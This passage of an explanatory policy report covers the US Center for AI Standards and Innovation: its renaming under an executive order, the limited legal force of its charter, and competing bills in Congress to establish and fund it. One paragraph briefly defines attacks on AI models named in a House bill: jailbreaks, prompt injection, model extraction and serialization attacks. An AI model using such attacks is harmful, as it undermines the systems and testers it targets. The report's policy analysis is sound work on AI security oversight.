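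Members of both parties still think the center is worth building on. On 13 October, the day after Reuters reported the plan to move the center's officials, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and Kratsios. They asked the administration to give the center enough money and technical expertise to keep up with frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They also wanted the center, the Department of Energy and its national laboratories to be able to test advanced models independently for serious national security risks, with qualified outside testers adding to the government's work.

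## What legal force does the change have, and could it be undone?

The renaming has almost no legal force outside the Commerce Department, and a later secretary could reverse it with another press release. Congress created NIST and assigned its duties, but the institute was a group of NIST employees with a name and a list of tasks. Lutnick could therefore change both, just as his predecessor, Gina Raimondo, could set up the institute in 2023.

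### The secretary's authority

The law that governs NIST authorizes the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to do what is needed to carry out the agency's purposes. Deciding which employees test AI models, and what to call their office, falls well within that authority. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed regulation and take comments before adopting it, but rules about an agency's own organization are exempt. Secretary Lutnick made the change without issuing even an organizational rule.

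Congress has some influence over such changes through its annual spending laws for Commerce, which have usually required the department to notify the appropriations committees 15 days before it uses funds to reorganize or rename an office. The committees can object during that time but cannot veto the change.

The center relies on powers that NIST already had. According to CounselStack, a legal reference site, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 added a section on AI to NIST's statute. That section requires NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and for testing AI systems for bias. Lutnick can decide which office does this work and how much effort it gets, but he can't cancel the duty. NIST must still support standards for bias testing, even though he left bias out of the June charter.

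The center works with outsiders through research contracts and memoranda, such as its agreements with OpenMined and the General Services Administration. The federal law on cooperative research agreements lets a laboratory keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years, so the center needs no special secrecy power to withhold such results if a company has signed one of these agreements.

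### Whom the charter binds

The center's staff have to follow the charter because it comes from the head of their department, but hardly anyone else has to. Commerce Secretary Lutnick listed the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security among the center's partners, but he cannot order other departments to take part. The president can, and in June 2026 he gave other agencies the lead on classified cyber tests without changing the charter.

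Developers can decline to take part, but refusing may have become riskier since June 2026, when Commerce used export controls to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models. A company might now cooperate partly to stay on good terms with the department, though this is a guess about motives, and a different bureau holds the export-control powers.

A court challenge to the charter would probably fail. Judges generally review only agency decisions that have legal consequences for someone, and nobody lost a right or gained an obligation on 3 June 2025. For the same reason, nobody could sue to make a future secretary keep the charter.

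### Executive Order 14434

The second renaming shows how easily the center's name can be changed. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order directs all executive departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents.

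The order did not create a new legal category. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, a lawyer's analysis published the next day, that the order defines "super intelligence" using the definition of AI already in federal law. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set, so a spam filter now counts as super intelligence. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the technology industry usually uses the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

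The order probably required the center to drop "AI" from its name, but not to adopt the name it now has. Agencies must use the new term on their websites and in public communications, where office names appear constantly. Trump exempted existing regulations, contracts and historical documents, according to Dickey, and the order does not apply to names that Congress has written into law. The center's name fits none of these exceptions. But neither Dickey nor Giella mentions any instruction about office names, and simply replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". Somebody instead added "Advancing" and put innovation before standards, perhaps to keep the abbreviation close to the old one.

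Other agencies have been slower or less thorough. NASA put the new term in the title of a 2024 explainer, Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?*, and said it was still working on its communications. Giella found both terms on a State Department page and "AI" in half of the 12 project names in an Energy Department announcement. NIST retitled its main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), within a day, but the page still links to the *AI Risk Management Framework* under its old name. So an agency could evidently leave some names alone, at least for a while, though Trump had called people who still use the old term "the enemy".

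The center had its new name by 12 October, when Reuters used it. The change seems to have had no announcement like Lutnick's in 2025, and NIST's list of the center's news does not include one.

The order does not bind anyone outside the executive branch. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that from next year Congress would not use "SI" unless it meant a frontier language model at or near superintelligence, according to Giella. Trump gave his science and technology assistant 60 days to propose a legal definition and possible changes to existing laws. The deadline was 28 November, and Giella's 6 December article mentions no proposal.

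A later president could revoke the order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. That would not automatically restore the center's old name, but the secretary could restore it.

### The 2025 and 2026 duties compared

The definition is the same, so "SI systems" in the center's duties means what "AI systems" meant before. The comparison below shows the text in the U.S. Department of Commerce press release beside the text now on NIST's page for the center.

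| Part of the charter | Change since June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Contact point for industry | "SI" for "AI" |
| Security guidelines and voluntary standards | "SI" for "AI"; "NIST staff" replaces the Information Technology Laboratory and other NIST organizations |
| Voluntary agreements; national security evaluations | "SI" for "AI"; the "demonstrable risks" clause and its three examples remain |
| US and adversary capabilities, foreign adoption, competition | "SI" for "AI" |
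| Vulnerabilities, foreign influence and backdoors | "SI" for "AI" |
| Coordination with other agencies | None |
| Foreign regulation and dominance of standards | "SI" for "AI"; "NIST staff" replaces the Information Technology Laboratory; the foreign-regulation clause remains |

The revised list replaces "AI" with "SI" nine times. Its coordination duty still refers to the Department of Defense, which Trump has also ordered renamed, so whoever revised the list probably did little more than search and replace.

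The laboratory's removal came at least six months before the order and has nothing to do with it. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* holds a copy of NIST's page from 20 March 2026, which already has "NIST staff" in both places. Someone had edited two of the six duties by then, apparently without an announcement. The edit may only have been meant to simplify the wording, and the center and the laboratory still work together on standards for AI agents. But officials can revise the charter on a web page, so it gives no secure role to the laboratory or anyone else it names.

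They can also change who runs the center without changing the text. Lutnick reportedly invited two White House officials to co-manage it in the spring of 2026, which didn't require changing any of the six duties.

### The House bill

Several members of Congress want to replace this arrangement with a law. The bill that has advanced furthest is H.R. 9363, the U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 18 June with co-sponsors from both parties. MeriTalk reported that a bipartisan task force he co-led in the previous Congress had recommended putting such a center into law.

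The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 a week later. It would amend the 2020 AI act to establish the body as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which has the same abbreviation, CAISI, as the name Lutnick chose. Because the new name would be written into law, an order limited to non-statutory documents could not change it.

The bill's list of duties begins with security measures and the risk of misuse. The draft of 16 June, posted by the House Science Committee (2026), names particular attacks, including jailbreaks, prompt injection (the planted instructions used in hijacking tests), extraction (copying a model by questioning it repeatedly) and serialization attacks (hiding malicious code in the file that stores a model). The June charter is less specific.

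The House Science Committee then added three subjects by voice vote: standards for AI agents, research on how to explain and interpret what models do, and trends in autonomous AI research and development. The last is one of the notable omissions from Lutnick's charter. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, proposed adding assessments of AI's safety for children but withdrew the amendment.

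Part of the bill would put the present arrangement into law. According to PolicyRisk's summary, company participation would be voluntary, and the center would have no new regulatory or enforcement power for five years after enactment. Other agencies could not use it to create new enforcement either. The center would also have to report to Congress each year on its budget, its goals, international competition and emerging capabilities.

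Like the charter, the bill covers foreign AI risks. Its stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in the "research, development, and evaluation" of AI systems. The same committee, House Science, approved an earlier version in September 2024. That version, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), used nearly the same sentence but specified evaluation of the systems' "robustness, resilience, and safety". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI endorsed it, but it never became law. The committee has since removed "safety" from the statement of purpose, much as Lutnick removed it from the institute's name.

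### Twenty million dollars or a hundred million

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would have to provide the money in a separate appropriations law. For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for the center, which means the center could receive less.

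Twenty million dollars would double that appropriation, but it is only about a third more than the center has this year if half of its federal technology loan is included. The amount would also stay flat, so at 3% inflation, $20 million in 2032 would buy what about $17 million buys in 2027.

Obernolte called the funding in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet know what the center would need, and said the right amount should be clearer by the time of a floor vote. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on specially paid technical experts, which PolicyRisk puts at 15. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, withdrew a proposal on funding and the reimbursement of loans.

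Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, suggested in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin* that the center should perhaps get more money than the amendments proposed, but he worried that a change might "undermine future progress on the bill". The low figure seems to reflect what the sponsors think they can pass more than what they think the work costs.

### The other bills

Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* on 26 February. The bill would put the center into law under the name Lutnick gave it and add a consortium, shared test beds and audits by government watchdogs, according to Congress.wiki's summary. The test beds, which would expire after seven years, and the provisions on international cooperation would restore some of the institute's work that Lutnick left out of the charter.

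Two House proposals would give the center a larger role than the June charter does. One of them, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516), would extend the center's purpose to the "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" of AI systems. That is close to the institute's old mission, but the bill would require NIST to establish the center only if Congress provided the money.

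The other is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 House discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk reports and hire independent auditors certified by the center, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The center would then help enforce a legal requirement for the first time, which might make companies more careful about what they show its testers. The draft would also override many state AI laws, so it is likely to face opposition for reasons that have little to do with the center.

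| Proposal | Name for the center | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Security and Innovation Act* (House) | Center for AI Security and Innovation | Committee vote, 25 June 2026 |
| *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act* (Senate) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Introduced, 26 February 2026 |
| *American Leadership in AI Act* (House) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Introduced |
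| *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (House) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

None of these bills had become law by early December. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, and another tracker, Modern Action, list nothing on H.R. 9363 after the committee vote, and there appears to be no record of a later step on the Senate bill. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 expires. Sponsors could still attach the text to a larger bill, as they did with the 2020 AI act, which became law as part of that year's defense authorization.

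### Would a statute protect the center?

A statute would prevent a secretary from abolishing the center by announcement alone. H.R. 9363 would also give the Secretary of Commerce three months to appoint a qualified director, according to the committee's substitute text (House Science Committee). The center has had only an acting head since Chris Fall left in the summer of 2026.

But under the bill, the secretary would still choose the director, and the appointment clause alone would not have stopped the White House from removing Collin Burns. The annual report to Congress would cover the center's spending and plans, which is different from publishing what the center finds in a particular model. The bill would also let the secretary study moving the center, according to PolicyRisk.

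A statute can require an office to exist and still leave it without enough people to do its job. Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency by law in 2018, but the agency has lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center.

A law could also lock the center into a narrow set of tasks. This would matter most if Congress copied the June charter word for word, because only another act of Congress could then remove the duty to oppose foreign regulation or widen the examples of demonstrable risks. H.R. 9363 is less restrictive, because a list of required duties normally leaves a secretary free to assign more work, and the committee has already added subjects that Lutnick left out. The five-year ban on new regulatory powers is a restriction, but the center has no regulatory powers now.

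Underfunding is the more serious objection. The committee gave the center three more subjects in June but no more money. Congress could later appropriate more than the authorized $20 million, but House rules would let a member object. The House often waives that rule, but $20 million would still become the starting point for every negotiation. Obernolte thinks the center probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

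Even so, passing the bill at $20 million seems better for the center than waiting for a perfect one. Its current appropriation is half that and has to be renewed every year, and supporters have been trying to establish the center in law since 2024. A low authorization is also easier to correct than a closure, because Congress can raise the figure in a later bill, but if the center closed, testers who left for industry might not come back.
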